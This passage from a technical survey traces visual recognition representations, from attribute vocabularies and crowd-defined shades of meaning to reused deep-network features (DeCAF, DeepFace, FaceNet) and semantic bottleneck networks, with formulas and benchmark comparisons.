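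*Discovering a Lexicon of Parts and Attributes* (2012) points out that both interactive methods assume a particular set of image features. A property that those features miss can never become a candidate. Maji instead asked people to describe the differences between two airplanes and collected the words they used most. These words are sure to describe differences that people notice, but a program may not be able to detect those differences.

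### Attributes nobody has to name

In *Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2013) used an algorithm instead of a person to choose the attributes. They represent the attributes as a matrix *A*, with one row per category and one column per attribute. Each entry is a number for how strongly that category has that attribute. The algorithm chooses these numbers, then trains a classifier for each column. For a new image *x*, the classifiers' scores form a list *f*(*x*), and the program picks the category whose row is closest to *f*(*x*).

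In a supplement, *Additional Remarks on Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition* (2013), the group proves a limit on the errors this can cause. Let ρ be the smallest distance between any two rows, and ε the average distance between an image's scores and the correct row. If the program mistakes category *y* for category *z*, the scores are closer to row *z* than to row *y*. The two distances add up to at least ρ, because the direct route between the rows can't be longer than a detour through *f*(*x*). The larger distance, to the correct row, must therefore be more than ρ/2. Since the average distance is only ε, this can't happen often:

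$$\text{share of errors}\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho}$$

For example, if the rows are at least 2 apart and the scores differ from the correct row by 0.3 on average, the program misclassifies at most 30 percent of the images. A large ρ means that the attributes separate the categories, and a small ε means that the classifiers can detect the attributes. The limit doesn't account for the third requirement for a vocabulary, that its attributes can be named.

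The algorithm keeps similar categories close together, which Yu and colleagues say can make the attributes easier to interpret. They could summarize one column as small land animals versus ocean animals and another as black versus not entirely black. The best description they found for a third was "like a rodent, unlike a tiger or a cloven-hoofed animal". A reader can tell from this which animals score high, but not what the classifier measures. They suggested moving each column to the nearest meaningful combination of known attributes, such as "black or white", but left this for later work.

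The method can also recognize animals for which it has no training photographs, a task that had seemed to require named attributes. Ten people each picked the five known animals that looked most like each new one, and the program averaged their choices to relate the new animals to the known ones. Yu and colleagues reported the best results on this task at the time. People still had to supply knowledge about the new animals, but they could do it by choosing similar animals instead of describing the new ones in words.

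### One word, several meanings

All these methods assume that an attribute has one correct value per image, which is doubtful for "formal" or "attractive". Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only the face labels on which all annotators agreed, but researchers more often took a majority vote.

Suppose six people out of ten call a shoe formal if it is shiny, and the other four call it formal if it has a high heel. By majority vote, a shiny flat shoe is formal and a dull high-heeled one isn't. Nobody made a mistake, but a classifier trained on these labels learns to detect shine, and its scores will seem wrong to four people in ten.

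Kovashka and Grauman's *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd* (2015) defines a "shade" of an attribute as a visual interpretation of its name that one or more people apply when judging images. The method finds shades from patterns in the labels, using hidden factors that explain how different people labeled the images. Clustering the images themselves would not reliably find shades, because it might separate boots from sandals, which has little to do with what "formal" means. On two datasets, the shades the method found matched the written reasons people gave for their labels. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement is about meaning and isn't just carelessness.

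If people differ consistently, a program can learn what each of them means. In their work on personalized search, Kovashka and Grauman started with a general model trained on many people's labels and adapted it to one user. Lad, Romera Paredes and colleagues, in *Knowing Who to Listen To*, identify the technique as an adaptive SVM. Its standard form is

$$\text{minimize}\quad \tfrac12\lVert w_u-w_g\rVert^2+C\sum_i\xi_i$$

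where *w_g* contains the general model's weights, *w_u* the user's, and each ξ*ᵢ* is the shortfall on one of the user's own labels. With no labels, the user's weights equal the general ones. As the user labels more images, the weights move away from the general ones, but only as far as those labels justify.

Kovashka and Grauman also inferred labels from a user's searches. For instance, someone who wants a shoe more formal than A but less formal than B implies that B is more formal than A. The adapted models predicted users' labels more accurately than the general model or a model trained on one user's labels alone, and users found what they were looking for sooner.

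Lad and colleagues objected that a single general model can adapt only so far. They trained 50 models of each shoe attribute and 100 of each scene attribute, with each model trained on a random selection of categories. For a new user, the program tests all of them on up to 30 images the user has labeled and averages the predictions of the best ones. This did better than adapting a single model. In one test on scenes, choosing models for each user gained about 2.5 percent over a single general model, but only about 1 percent over averaging all the models without personal labels. So a good part of that gain came from using many models rather than learning what a user meant.

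Personal meanings can also make corrections backfire, as in the duck example. A user might call a shoe "formal" because it has heels, while the final classifier learned its weights from "formal" scores that measure shine.

### Vocabularies from language models

By 2023, researchers could use a language model to name visual properties. A typical prompt asks which visual features distinguish a given bird species from other birds in a photograph. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, and *Language in a Bottle*, by Yang and colleagues, both use the language model GPT-3 to write candidate concepts for each category. Yang and colleagues' system, LaBo, then selects a varied set of phrases that distinguish the categories. Both systems connect the phrases to pictures using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

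A language model makes an expert's list easy to produce, but it writes the list without looking at the photographs. CLIP's score for "red shoulder patch" may also reflect everything else associated with those words in its training captions. Berg and colleagues' "wedding" classifier had the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

*Discover-then-Name*, by Rao and colleagues (2024), instead resembles Parikh and Grauman's loop with no person involved. It breaks CLIP's internal image features into many directions, only a few of which are active for any image, and names each direction after the word whose CLIP representation is closest. Some word is always closest, so even a direction that separates elephants from giraffes in a way nobody could describe gets a name. Parikh and Grauman's workers could rate such a boundary as very subtle.

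Earlier work had suggested that CLIP classifies images better when the prompt includes a generated description as well as the category's name. In *Waffling Around for Performance* (2023), Roth and colleagues replaced these descriptions with random words and characters and got similar accuracy on average. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over many different prompts rather than from the descriptions' meaning. Their prompts still contained the category name, so the experiment doesn't test a strict bottleneck. Mahinpei and colleagues did test one with their random boundaries, and also got high accuracy once there were enough of them.

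Checking generated names therefore requires comparing them with people's labels, as Duan and colleagues did for "orange leg". In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues (2025) found that concept labels from vision-language models can differ considerably from experts' annotations, depending on the task.

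## How learned features overtook named representations on benchmarks, 2012–2015

LaBo and similar systems connect their concepts to pictures through CLIP, a network that other researchers had trained for another purpose. This kind of reuse became common in computer vision between 2012 and 2014, starting with networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the annual ImageNet challenge. Features from these networks did better than attributes and object detectors on several benchmarks, although other methods without named outputs had often already outperformed those attributes and detectors.

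### A classifier bank without names

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 challenge with a network of five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. A single copy of the network misclassified 40.7 percent of the validation images. The competition entry averaged the predictions of seven copies and misclassified 36.7 percent.

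A year later, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, tested whether the hidden layers of this network could describe images for other tasks. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Train the network on the ImageNet labels, then freeze its weights.
2. Remove the final layer, which computes the 1,000 category scores.
3. Run each image of the new task through the remaining layers and record the activations of a late hidden layer.
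4. Train a linear classifier on these activations.

The last step follows the classeme method, with activations in place of classifier scores. Donahue and colleagues describe their approach as part of a "concept-bank paradigm" and cite classemes, Object Bank and the LSCOM vocabulary as earlier examples. But each entry in those banks came from a classifier or detector trained for one named category. In the network, only the final layer has named outputs, and the second step removes that layer.

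In principle, a linear classifier trained on the unnamed activations of a network's last hidden layer can match any linear classifier trained on the network's raw scores for named categories. Each score is a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant, so any weighted sum of the scores is also a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

A classifier that receives only a network's category scores can miss differences that are present in the activations used to compute them. Suppose the only category is "school bus" and its score is 2*h*₁ + *h*₂, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations of two units. A photograph with activations of 1 and 0 and another with activations of 0 and 2 both score 2, so a classifier can distinguish them from the activations but not from the score. Many such differences disappear when a network computes 1,000 scores from 4,096 activations.

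More inputs also mean more weights to fit, so the activations could still do worse in practice. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, provide some evidence that they don't. They used OverFeat, a public network with a similar structure, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They trained linear SVMs on the output of each layer to recognize the 20 object categories of the Pascal VOC benchmark. Performance generally rose with depth, except at the last two fully connected layers, which presumably include the one with the 1,000 named scores. Those scores were apparently not the best description of the images, even though ImageNet covers more or less all of the 20 categories.

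### First tests of the reused features

Donahue and colleagues first tested the network's features on Caltech-101, a benchmark of 101 object categories. With 30 training images per category, a linear SVM on these features reached 86.9 percent accuracy, compared with 84.3 percent for an earlier method that combined five hand-designed features. They point out that their network had also learned from ImageNet, while the earlier method used no outside images.

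With random weights, the network's features did about as well as traditional hand-designed ones. The arrangement of the layers alone accounted for that performance, and training accounted for the network's advantage over the older features. Random detectors had also done reasonably well in Object Bank.

Another experiment compared features using the same classifier and training images. It trained a linear SVM on Amazon product pictures of office objects and tested it on webcam photographs of them. Accuracy was 11 percent with SURF, a hand-designed feature, and 54 percent with activations from the last hidden layer. Because the two collections differ in background and image quality, this is good evidence that the learned features transferred better to new conditions.

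Razavian and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks. Their plain version passes 4,096 activations from the first fully connected layer to a linear SVM. Their augmented version also rescales the activations, makes 16 copies of each image by cropping, rotating and mirroring it, and adds up the SVM's responses to a test image's copies. On indoor scenes, birds and flowers, the plain version fell short of the best listed method that didn't use a deep network, but the augmented version beat it.

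### Faces

Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) applied much the same method to faces in *DeepFace*. They trained a network on 4.4 million Facebook photographs to recognize which of 4,030 people each one showed. Its final layer therefore had one output per person, rather like a set of simile classifiers for whole faces. They then removed this layer and kept the activations of the layer before it.

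DeepFace also aligns faces more thoroughly than the 2009 system did. It locates 67 points on the face, matches them to a general 3D model and warps the picture so that the face looks straight ahead. To compare two photographs, it then calculates a number for each activation:

$$d_i=\frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{a_i+b_i}$$

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the normalized activations of unit *i* in the two photographs. An SVM learns a weight for each *dᵢ*. As in the formula of Kumar and colleagues, the same difference counts for more when the values are near zero. Activations of 0.8 and 0.6 give a *dᵢ* of 0.03, while 0.2 and 0 give 0.2. In the 2009 system, a score near zero meant that the classifier was unsure about a named attribute, whereas zero in DeepFace means that an unnamed unit is inactive.

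A single network reached 97.00 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and a combination of several reached 97.35 percent. People who saw only a tight crop of each face had scored 97.53 percent. Taigman and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed.

| Alignment | Features | Accuracy on LFW |
|---|---|---|
| None | Network | 87.9% |
| 2D | Network | 94.3% |
| 3D | Hand-designed | 91.4% |
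| 3D | Network, no training on LFW pairs | 95.92% |
| 3D | Network, with training on LFW pairs | 97.00% |

Without alignment, the network was only 2.6 points better than the 2009 system of attributes and similes, partly because the crop sometimes cut off parts of the face. Hand-designed features with 3D alignment were about six points better than the 2009 system, so much of the improvement since then didn't require learned features.

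Methods without deep networks had scored higher than the named outputs years earlier. Taigman and colleagues list one from 2012 at 92.42 percent and another from 2013 at 96.33 percent. The 2013 method learned from 99,773 labeled photographs of 2,995 people, so it too had far more identity labels than the simile classifiers, which learned from 60 reference people.

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, dropped the step of training a classifier and then removing its last layer. They objected that with this approach "one has to hope" that the hidden layer works for new faces. Their network turns each face into 128 numbers, called an embedding, and training acts directly on the distances between embeddings. Each training example has two photographs of one person, *a* and *p*, and one photograph of someone else, *n*. The loss is

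$$\max\!\big(0,\ \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2+0.2\big)$$

where *f* gives the embedding. If the squared distance is 0.5 for the matching pair and 0.6 for the other, the loss is 0.1. It falls to zero once the second distance reaches 0.7. To verify a new pair, the program only checks whether the distance is below a threshold.

FaceNet reached 98.87 percent accuracy on LFW with a fixed crop and 99.63 percent when a face detector first aligned the faces. The higher figure means about 22 errors in 6,000 pairs. Thirteen of these were pairs labeled as matches that FaceNet rejected, and five of those labels were wrong.

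The 128 numbers are a strict bottleneck because the decision depends on nothing else, but they have no names. In a separate test on other photographs, Schroff and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between 128 numbers and 64, about as many as the 65 attributes of 2009.

### Before and after on four benchmarks

The table compares named representations with later methods. The third column gives the best result listed in the network papers or the earlier comparisons for a method with neither named outputs nor a deep network. All figures are accuracy percentages.

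| Benchmark | Named outputs | No names, no deep network | Network features | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 85.29 (attributes and similes) | 96.33 | 97.35 (DeepFace); 99.63 (FaceNet) | Training faces, identity labels, alignment, rules on outside data |
| MIT Indoor | 37.6 (Object Bank) | 64.0 | 58.4 (plain); 69.0 (augmented) | Number and type of outside labels; extra copies of each image for 69.0 |
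| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 28–29 (attributes alone); 43.4 (attributes trained for species) | 56.8 | 53.3 and 58.75 (plain); 61.8 (augmented); 64.96 (with part detectors) | ImageNet training; given boxes around the test birds; use of part labels |
| Caltech-256 | 36 (classemes); 39 (Object Bank) | 42 (LP-β) | Not tested in *DeCAF* or by Razavian and colleagues | No network result to compare |

None of these rows isolates the effect of naming the outputs. MIT Indoor comes closest to a fair comparison of representations, because Object Bank and OverFeat both learn from images outside the benchmark, stay fixed afterward, and pass their outputs to a linear classifier. OverFeat's plain features scored about 21 points higher than Object Bank's.

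However, OverFeat learned from 1.2 million labeled images, while Object Bank's detectors learned from roughly 20,000 to 40,000, though these had hand-drawn boxes. The row is a fair comparison of two finished descriptors, but it can't isolate the effect of using named features.

The augmented result is even less comparable to Object Bank's, because the extra copies and rescaling added 10.6 points and Object Bank used neither. Two methods with neither named outputs nor a deep network also scored higher than the plain network features. One summarized hand-designed measurements in more than 200,000 numbers and reached 60.8 percent. The other learned its own part detectors, which took weeks, and reached 64.0 percent.

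Donahue and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of features on birds. They took an existing method that had reached 50.98 percent accuracy, kept its predictions of where the bird's parts were, and replaced its hand-designed features with the network's, which raised accuracy to 64.96 percent. The 14-point gain reflects the learned features and the ImageNet images used to train them, but neither version used attributes.

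Branson and colleagues found a ten-point gap between classifying species directly and classifying them through an attribute bottleneck. This is better evidence about attributes because both programs used the same features and training images.

Small differences in the bird row mean little, because the two plain results, 53.3 and 58.75 percent, came from nearly the same method with different networks and linear classifiers.

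Caltech-256 does not provide a before-and-after comparison here. Caltech-101 cannot replace it because it has fewer categories and that test has no results for classemes or Object Bank.

The LFW row is the least fair comparison because the methods used such different amounts of data. The simile classifiers used a development set of 16,597 photographs, DeepFace used 4.4 million, and FaceNet used 100 to 200 million photographs of about 8 million people. Taigman and colleagues label some DeepFace results "unsupervised" or "restricted" because those versions made limited use of LFW's own labels. But under the rules Learned-Miller and colleagues published in 2014, DeepFace and FaceNet belong in the most permissive category with the simile classifiers, because all three learn from identity labels on photographs from outside LFW. PubFig doesn't offer a second comparison because Columbia University's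 results page lists only the attribute classifiers.

### Better attribute scores, outside the pipeline

Attribute prediction also moved to network features. Razavian and colleagues used them to predict the 64 object attributes of Farhadi and colleagues. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so guessing gives 50 percent. The average was 73.0 percent for the original classifiers, 89.0 percent for plain network features and 91.5 percent for augmented ones.

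Even with better features, attribute classification still depended on the object categories. The plain version scored 91.7 when the training and test categories were the same and 82.2 when they differed. Augmentation raised both scores by two to three points, so the gap remained similar. Such a drop would be expected if the classifiers still relied on correlated context, though the new photographs may also have been harder. An earlier method scored 90.2 when the categories differed, well above both versions.

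On nine attributes of people, such as "has glasses" and "is male", the augmented features reached an average precision of 73.0. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 69.9, even though it had learned from labeled body parts. For glasses, however, the network features scored 42.5, compared with 55.6 for another part-based method. The network features described the whole person at once, which probably made small details such as glasses easy to miss. A network designed for attributes raised the average over all nine to 78.98.

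*DeCAF* also provides evidence that unnamed features contain information about named properties. When Donahue and colleagues plotted images by their late-layer activations, indoor and outdoor pictures formed separate groups, although no one had trained the network on that distinction. A similar plot using GIST didn't show this separation. After the network is trained, a linear classifier can be fitted to its activations on labeled pictures to identify which ones are "indoor".

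*Face Attribute Prediction Using Off-the-Shelf CNN Features* (2016) applied this approach to faces. The 2009 system first computed attribute scores from a photograph, then used them to make the verification decision. With reused network features, the attribute classifier and the verification program can both use the same activations, without needing each other's output.

Correcting a wrong "mustache" score in such a system would not change the verification decision, though it would still affect a search for men with mustaches.

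## Deep networks with explicit semantic layers, 2014–2019

Once attribute classifiers and verification programs could share the same unnamed activations, deep networks mostly either predicted attributes as a final output or used attribute labels only during training. Around 2018, several groups again built networks that had to base their decisions on named outputs.

### Attributes as end products and as extra targets

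Zhang, Paluri and colleagues introduced PANDA in 2014. It detects body parts in typical poses, computes features for each part with a separate network, and passes the combined features to a linear classifier for each attribute. PANDA raised average precision on the nine attributes of people to 78.98.

In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2015), Liu, Luo and colleagues used one network to find the face and another to predict 40 attributes. They first trained the second network to identify individual people, and found that some of its hidden units already responded to attributes before it was trained on any attribute labels. The attribute scores are the system's final output, so no later stage uses them to predict a label.

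Other networks learn named outputs alongside the final task. ScenarioNet, for example, finds groups of objects that often occur together and learns to predict these groups as well as the final label. Even specialists can find it hard to tell an extra training target like this from a bottleneck. *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps* (Marcos, Lobry and Tuia, 2019) lists ScenarioNet among networks with a semantic bottleneck. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos, Fong and colleagues, 2020), by the same three researchers and others, points out that the final decision doesn't necessarily depend on the groups ScenarioNet detects.

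### Captions, tissue maps and lists of objects

In *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) replaced the image with text. Their program generates a caption, then generates ten questions about the image one at a time and answers each. For a photograph of a meal, the caption might mention only a table, while a later answer adds that there are drinks on it. An encoder turns the caption, questions and answers into 512 numbers, which are the only input to the final step.

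The group tested the design on everyday photographs by predicting which of 80 kinds of object each one contained.

| What the classifier receives | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Image features | 61.1 |
| Generated caption | 51.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 49.9 |
| All generated text | 56.0 |
| Generated text and image features | 64.2 |
| Human captions and answers | 72.2 |

Using only generated text lowered the score by about five points. Human captions and answers gave a much better result than image features, so a short text can contain enough information for this task. The generated text was worse than the human text because the program missed objects or described them wrongly.

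Bucher and colleagues also used the text to search for pictures with similar content. Their top eight results scored 59.3 out of 100, compared with 47.6 for an earlier method that used image features. However, the test counted pictures as similar if their human-written captions were similar, which favors a system that compares text.

The decision depends only on words, but the questions can reveal as much about the image as the answers. The part of the program that writes the questions receives the image, so it can reveal that there is a zebra by asking what color the zebra is. After its final training for classification, 88 percent of the dialogs contained the name of an object category. A reader can see this information in the dialog, unlike information carried by small differences between scores.

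The text is also easy to edit. In one example, the researchers changed "zebras" to "cows" in an answer, increased the number of animals by one, and reran the search with the new description.

In a larger test, users judged whether the text for 1,000 images supported the right labels. They found 521 of the 1,202 errors, and about 60 percent of their warnings were correct. Discarding the labels they distrusted, about 4 percent of the total, raised average precision from 54.3 to 84.2. Discarding the 7 percent that the classifier was least confident about raised it only to 66.1. But the users also saw the photographs, so they could have found errors without relying on the text.

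*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) returns to a text-only design and reports competitive accuracy on six benchmarks. Some concept bottleneck models with stronger image networks are more accurate on several of them.

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) uses tissue maps of the eye as the intermediate output. One network converts a three-dimensional scan of the retina into several possible maps, and a second uses them to estimate the probability of each diagnosis and how urgently the patient needs a specialist. According to *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, a summary in *EBioMedicine*, the system covers more than 50 eye conditions and has four levels of referral, from observation to urgent.

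De Fauw and colleagues report that the system matched or exceeded experts. The tissue maps also made the system much quicker to adapt to a different type of scanner. A new scanner changes only how the tissue looks, so the second network can keep working from the same kind of map. A doctor can compare a map with the scan, but would have to run the second network again to see how correcting the map changes the output.

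*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) made it much easier to follow how a model gets from named outputs to an answer. Its system answers questions about computer-generated pictures of simple solids. One network converts the picture into a table of each object's size, shape, color, material and position, and another converts the question into a short program. For "How many red cubes are there?", the program selects the red objects, then the cubes among them, and counts those. The system answered 99.8 percent of questions correctly on CLEVR, a benchmark of such pictures.

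Anyone can work out the effect of correcting the table. If it lists a red cube as blue, changing the entry to red raises the count of red cubes by one. Apart from positions, the entries are categories rather than scores, so they can't encode extra information in decimal places. But CLEVR suits this design unusually well because its creators generated every picture from a list of objects with exactly these properties, and no such list exists for a photograph of a street.

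### Landscape beauty as a sum of attributes

In 2019, Marcos and colleagues predicted how beautiful people would find a landscape. They used public ratings of outdoor photographs from the United Kingdom, and learned 33 attributes, such as "rugged", "ocean" and "metal", from a separate collection. A convolutional network produces a coarse map for each attribute, and the system adds up the maps:

$$y=b+\sum_i w_i\sum_p T_i(p)\,A_i(p)$$

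Here *Aᵢ*(*p*) is the strength of attribute *i* at position *p*, *Tᵢ*(*p*) is a learned weight for that position, *wᵢ* is a weight for the whole attribute, and *b* is a constant. For instance, "farming" tends to raise the score when it appears in the lower half of a picture and lower it when it appears in the top third. Because the score is a sum, a reader can see exactly how much each attribute contributed.

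Checking the network's label maps can reveal some mistakes. In one photograph, the network labeled a reflection in water as road, which lowered the beauty score. A person who sees this error in the "road" map can tell that the score is probably too low.

The network with the bottleneck had a root mean square error of 1.01, compared with 0.987 for a similar network without one. Training the attribute network first and keeping it fixed, instead of training both parts together, raised the error to 1.24.

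The available measurements suggest that joint training made the attribute scores more faithful to their names. Attribute errors counted ten times as much as beauty errors, and average precision on the attributes rose from 0.331 to 0.418. On 90 landscape photographs that four people labeled, it was 0.501, about the same as the average agreement between those people (0.496). However, average precision doesn't detect leakage.

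A fixed list can also omit something that matters in a particular picture. A vintage tram may make a scene more beautiful, but the system could represent it only through attributes such as "metal" and "transport", which usually lower the score.

A simple sum also gives "road" the same effect whatever surrounds it. In 2020, Marcos and colleagues therefore combined attributes into groups:

$$z_i=\prod_j a_j^{G_{ij}}$$

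where *aⱼ* is the probability of attribute *j* and the weights *Gᵢⱼ* of each group add up to 1. Suppose a group gives "mountain" and "road" a weight of one half each. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the group scores √0.36, or 0.6. If either is 0, so is the group. The system can then treat a mountain road differently from a road past a factory. Its predictions were as accurate as an ordinary network's on photographs from Flickr, but slightly less accurate on the original collection.

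### A concept layer inside a finished network

Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, added named outputs to a network that already worked well. The network, PSPNet, assigns each pixel of a street photograph to one of 19 classes, such as road, building or person. They changed it as follows:

1. They started with a PSPNet trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs.
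2. They froze the network and trained linear classifiers to detect named concepts from the activations of one layer. The labels came from Broden+, a separate collection in which people had marked parts and materials pixel by pixel.
3. They inserted these classifiers as a new layer, so that all later layers received only the concept scores. They then retrained the later layers on street photographs and left everything before them unchanged.

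The main version has 70 concepts: 11 materials, such as brick and skin, and 59 parts, such as a car's headlight or a bicycle's saddle. Losch and colleagues left out whole objects, such as cars, because detecting those would move the final task to an earlier layer. The parts still give a good deal of information about the final class, because "car door" and "bus door" are separate concepts and an accurate "car door" score already identifies a car.

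Overlap measures how well a predicted region matches the true one. It is the area the two regions share, divided by the area covered by either or both. If a true building region has 100 pixels, the predicted region has 80, and they share 70, the overlap is 70/110, or 64 percent. The table gives the average overlap over the 19 classes and the share of pixels the network labeled correctly.

| Position of the concept layer | Activations replaced by 70 scores | Mean overlap | Correct pixels |
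|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | | 78.5 | 95.2 |
| None, retrained for as long | | 76.2 | 95.6 |
| Block 1 | 128 | 74.4 | 95.5 |
| Block 2 | 256 | 74.7 | 95.5 |
| Block 3 | 512 | 73.1 | 95.1 |
| Block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2 | 95.5 |
| Pyramid module | 4,096 | 72.8 | 94.7 |
| Second-to-last layer | 512 | 65.1 | 94.3 |

At block 4, the network with the concept layer and an ordinary network given equal retraining had the same overlap, 2.3 points below the original network's. This is strong evidence that the bottleneck itself caused little of the drop there. Losch and colleagues explain that retraining optimizes a loss closer to pixel accuracy than to overlap, which would account for the slight rise in correctly classified pixels.

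The good result after block 4 depends on the several layers that follow, which can still combine the concept scores. Almost nothing follows the second-to-last layer, so overlap was lowest there, where a reader could most easily trace how the scores led to the decision. Marcos and colleagues similarly argue that the highly nonlinear layers after the bottleneck make its effect on the output hard to study.

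Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) repeated the test in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, a later version of the paper, using a baseline they trained themselves. The original PSPNet scored 77.6, and the version with 70 concepts after the fourth stage scored 77.4. A second street-scene network lost 1.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the layer's position. The small loss at the best position was therefore not due to chance in a single training run.

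### Deleting the evidence for buildings

To check whether the later layers used the concepts sensibly, Losch and colleagues intervened on many concepts at once. They set all positive scores for concepts related to one class to zero and ran the rest of the network again. The table shows the overlap for six classes when the concept layer is at block 4.

| Concepts removed | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorbike | Bicycle |
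|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| Building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| Car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Motorbike | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| Bicycle | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |

Removing the building concepts eliminated correct predictions of buildings and barely affected cars. The side effects mostly make sense. Removing the bicycle concepts also harmed motorbike predictions, because both vehicles have wheels and handlebars. In one example, the network labeled a building as a wall after the building concepts were removed. If this happened often, it would help explain the low overlap score for walls, since overlap falls when a predicted region extends beyond the actual object.

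The effect was weaker when the concept layer came after the pyramid module, where overlap for buildings fell only to 25.5. The pyramid module combines information from across the image, so other concept scores may also have indicated that a building was present.

This is good evidence that the decision depends on the named scores, but a "building window" score that actually detected large flat surfaces could pass the same test.

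The concept scores helped explain some errors. The network labeled several orange construction beacons as people with high confidence, and the concept layer gave them an unusually high "skin" score, probably because of their color. In another photograph, the network labeled a person in a doorway as part of the building. The scores for legs, torso and feet were all low, so the earlier layers had already failed to detect the person.

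Losch and colleagues also grouped similar errors to look for general patterns, but the average group contained errors from only about 1.3 images for people and 1.4 for cars. Most groups therefore show what went wrong in one photograph rather than a type of mistake the network often makes.

They also used the concept scores to estimate how reliable each prediction was. Predictions were 99 percent accurate for the 76.3 percent of pixels rated most reliable. But ranking pixels by the network's own confidence worked slightly better, so this use didn't require named concepts.

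### Concepts unrelated to the street

Accuracy fell as the number of concepts decreased. With the layer after the pyramid module, mean overlap was 76.4 with all 377 concepts, 72.8 with 70, 65.1 with 36, and 26.0 with six. Even with six concepts, the network labeled 82.1 percent of pixels correctly, presumably because a few classes, such as road and building, cover most of a street photograph.

Losch and colleagues then tested whether the choice of concepts mattered by comparing sets of relevant concepts with random sets of irrelevant ones, using 6 to 86 concepts. The relevant sets gave clearly better pixel accuracy when they were small, especially below about 60 concepts, but the difference was negligible at 86.

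This weakens one argument for the system's interpretability. If a network can segment streets almost as well using concepts unrelated to streets, its accuracy can't show that it uses the relevant concepts for what they mean. As with the random detectors in Object Bank, a large enough collection of measurements can describe an image regardless of what they are named. The concept layer also supplies a full set of scores at each of many positions, so later layers receive a lot of information about the image.

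The test used pixel accuracy, which can hide large differences in less common classes. Reducing the number of concepts from 377 to 36 lowered pixel accuracy by only 2.4 points but mean overlap by 11.3. The irrelevant concepts might therefore have done noticeably worse on people or motorbikes. Still, the overlap figures suggest that unrelated concepts can help. Going from 70 to 162 concepts raised mean overlap by 3.2 points, even though the added concepts related to animals, which aren't among the 19 classes.

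A result from the 2021 version also suggests leakage. The concept layer normally passes on raw scores, which can be any number. When Losch and colleagues converted them to probabilities with the softmax function, overlap after the pyramid module fell from 74.7 to 43.0. Softmax turns part scores of 5, 1 and −2, for example, into probabilities of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.001, which nearly erases the difference between the two lower scores. The later layers may have relied on such differences, but they may also have been harder to train on such small inputs.

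None of this proves that the 70 relevant scores have the wrong names. Checking the names requires comparing each score with the places where its concept appears.

### Measuring how well channels match concepts

A short paper by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, proposed a measure of inspectability called the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC), which also appears in the 2021 version. AUiC builds on Network Dissection, a 2017 method that looks for individual channels (the separate maps that a layer produces) that match human concepts.

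The program turns each channel into a yes-or-no map by choosing a threshold. It then compares the map *M* with the region *L* where people marked a concept, and computes

$$m=\tfrac12\left(\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}+\frac{|\overline M\cap\overline L|}{|\overline M\cup\overline L|}\right)$$

The first fraction is the usual overlap, and the second is the overlap of the areas outside the two regions. The program tries different thresholds and concepts and keeps the highest value, *m*\*, for each channel. The final score is

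$$\text{AUiC}=2\int_{0.5}^{1}\big(\text{share of channels with } m^*\ge\xi\big)\,d\xi$$

If four channels have best values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.5, they contribute areas of 0.4, 0.2, 0.05 and 0. The average is 0.1625, and doubling it gives an AUiC of 0.325, where a perfect score is 1.

The second fraction in *m* makes small concepts easier to identify. With ordinary overlap, the channel trained to detect hair matched "torso" and "painted" best. With the new measure, its best matches were "person" at 0.57 and "hair" at 0.55. Losch and colleagues present this as an accurate identification, but the match is weak. A map with no active pixels scores almost 0.5 for a small concept, because it is correctly empty across nearly the whole image. At 0.55, the ordinary overlap with hair could be as low as 10 percent.

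Some of this mismatch may come from the network's coarse maps and from testing it on pictures unlike street scenes. Adding the supervised concept layer raised AUiC on this broad test collection from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2 in the later layers, which means the channels matched concepts much better than before, but still far from perfectly.

The measure also evaluates each channel only at its best threshold, whereas the next layer receives the full range of scores. A channel could respond strongly to wheels and weakly to windows, and later layers could use both responses. To detect this, Losch and colleagues added a stability score that compares the match across all thresholds with the match at the best one. The score was 0.099 for the supervised layer after the fourth stage, only slightly above the original network's 0.077.

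Another kind of bottleneck uses no concept labels. Its channels are divided into small groups, and only one channel in each group can be active at each position. Its stability score was 0.945 after the fourth stage because the channels are either on or off. On the second street-scene network, its AUiC for the 19 street classes was close to 0.6, compared with about 0.05 for the original channels.

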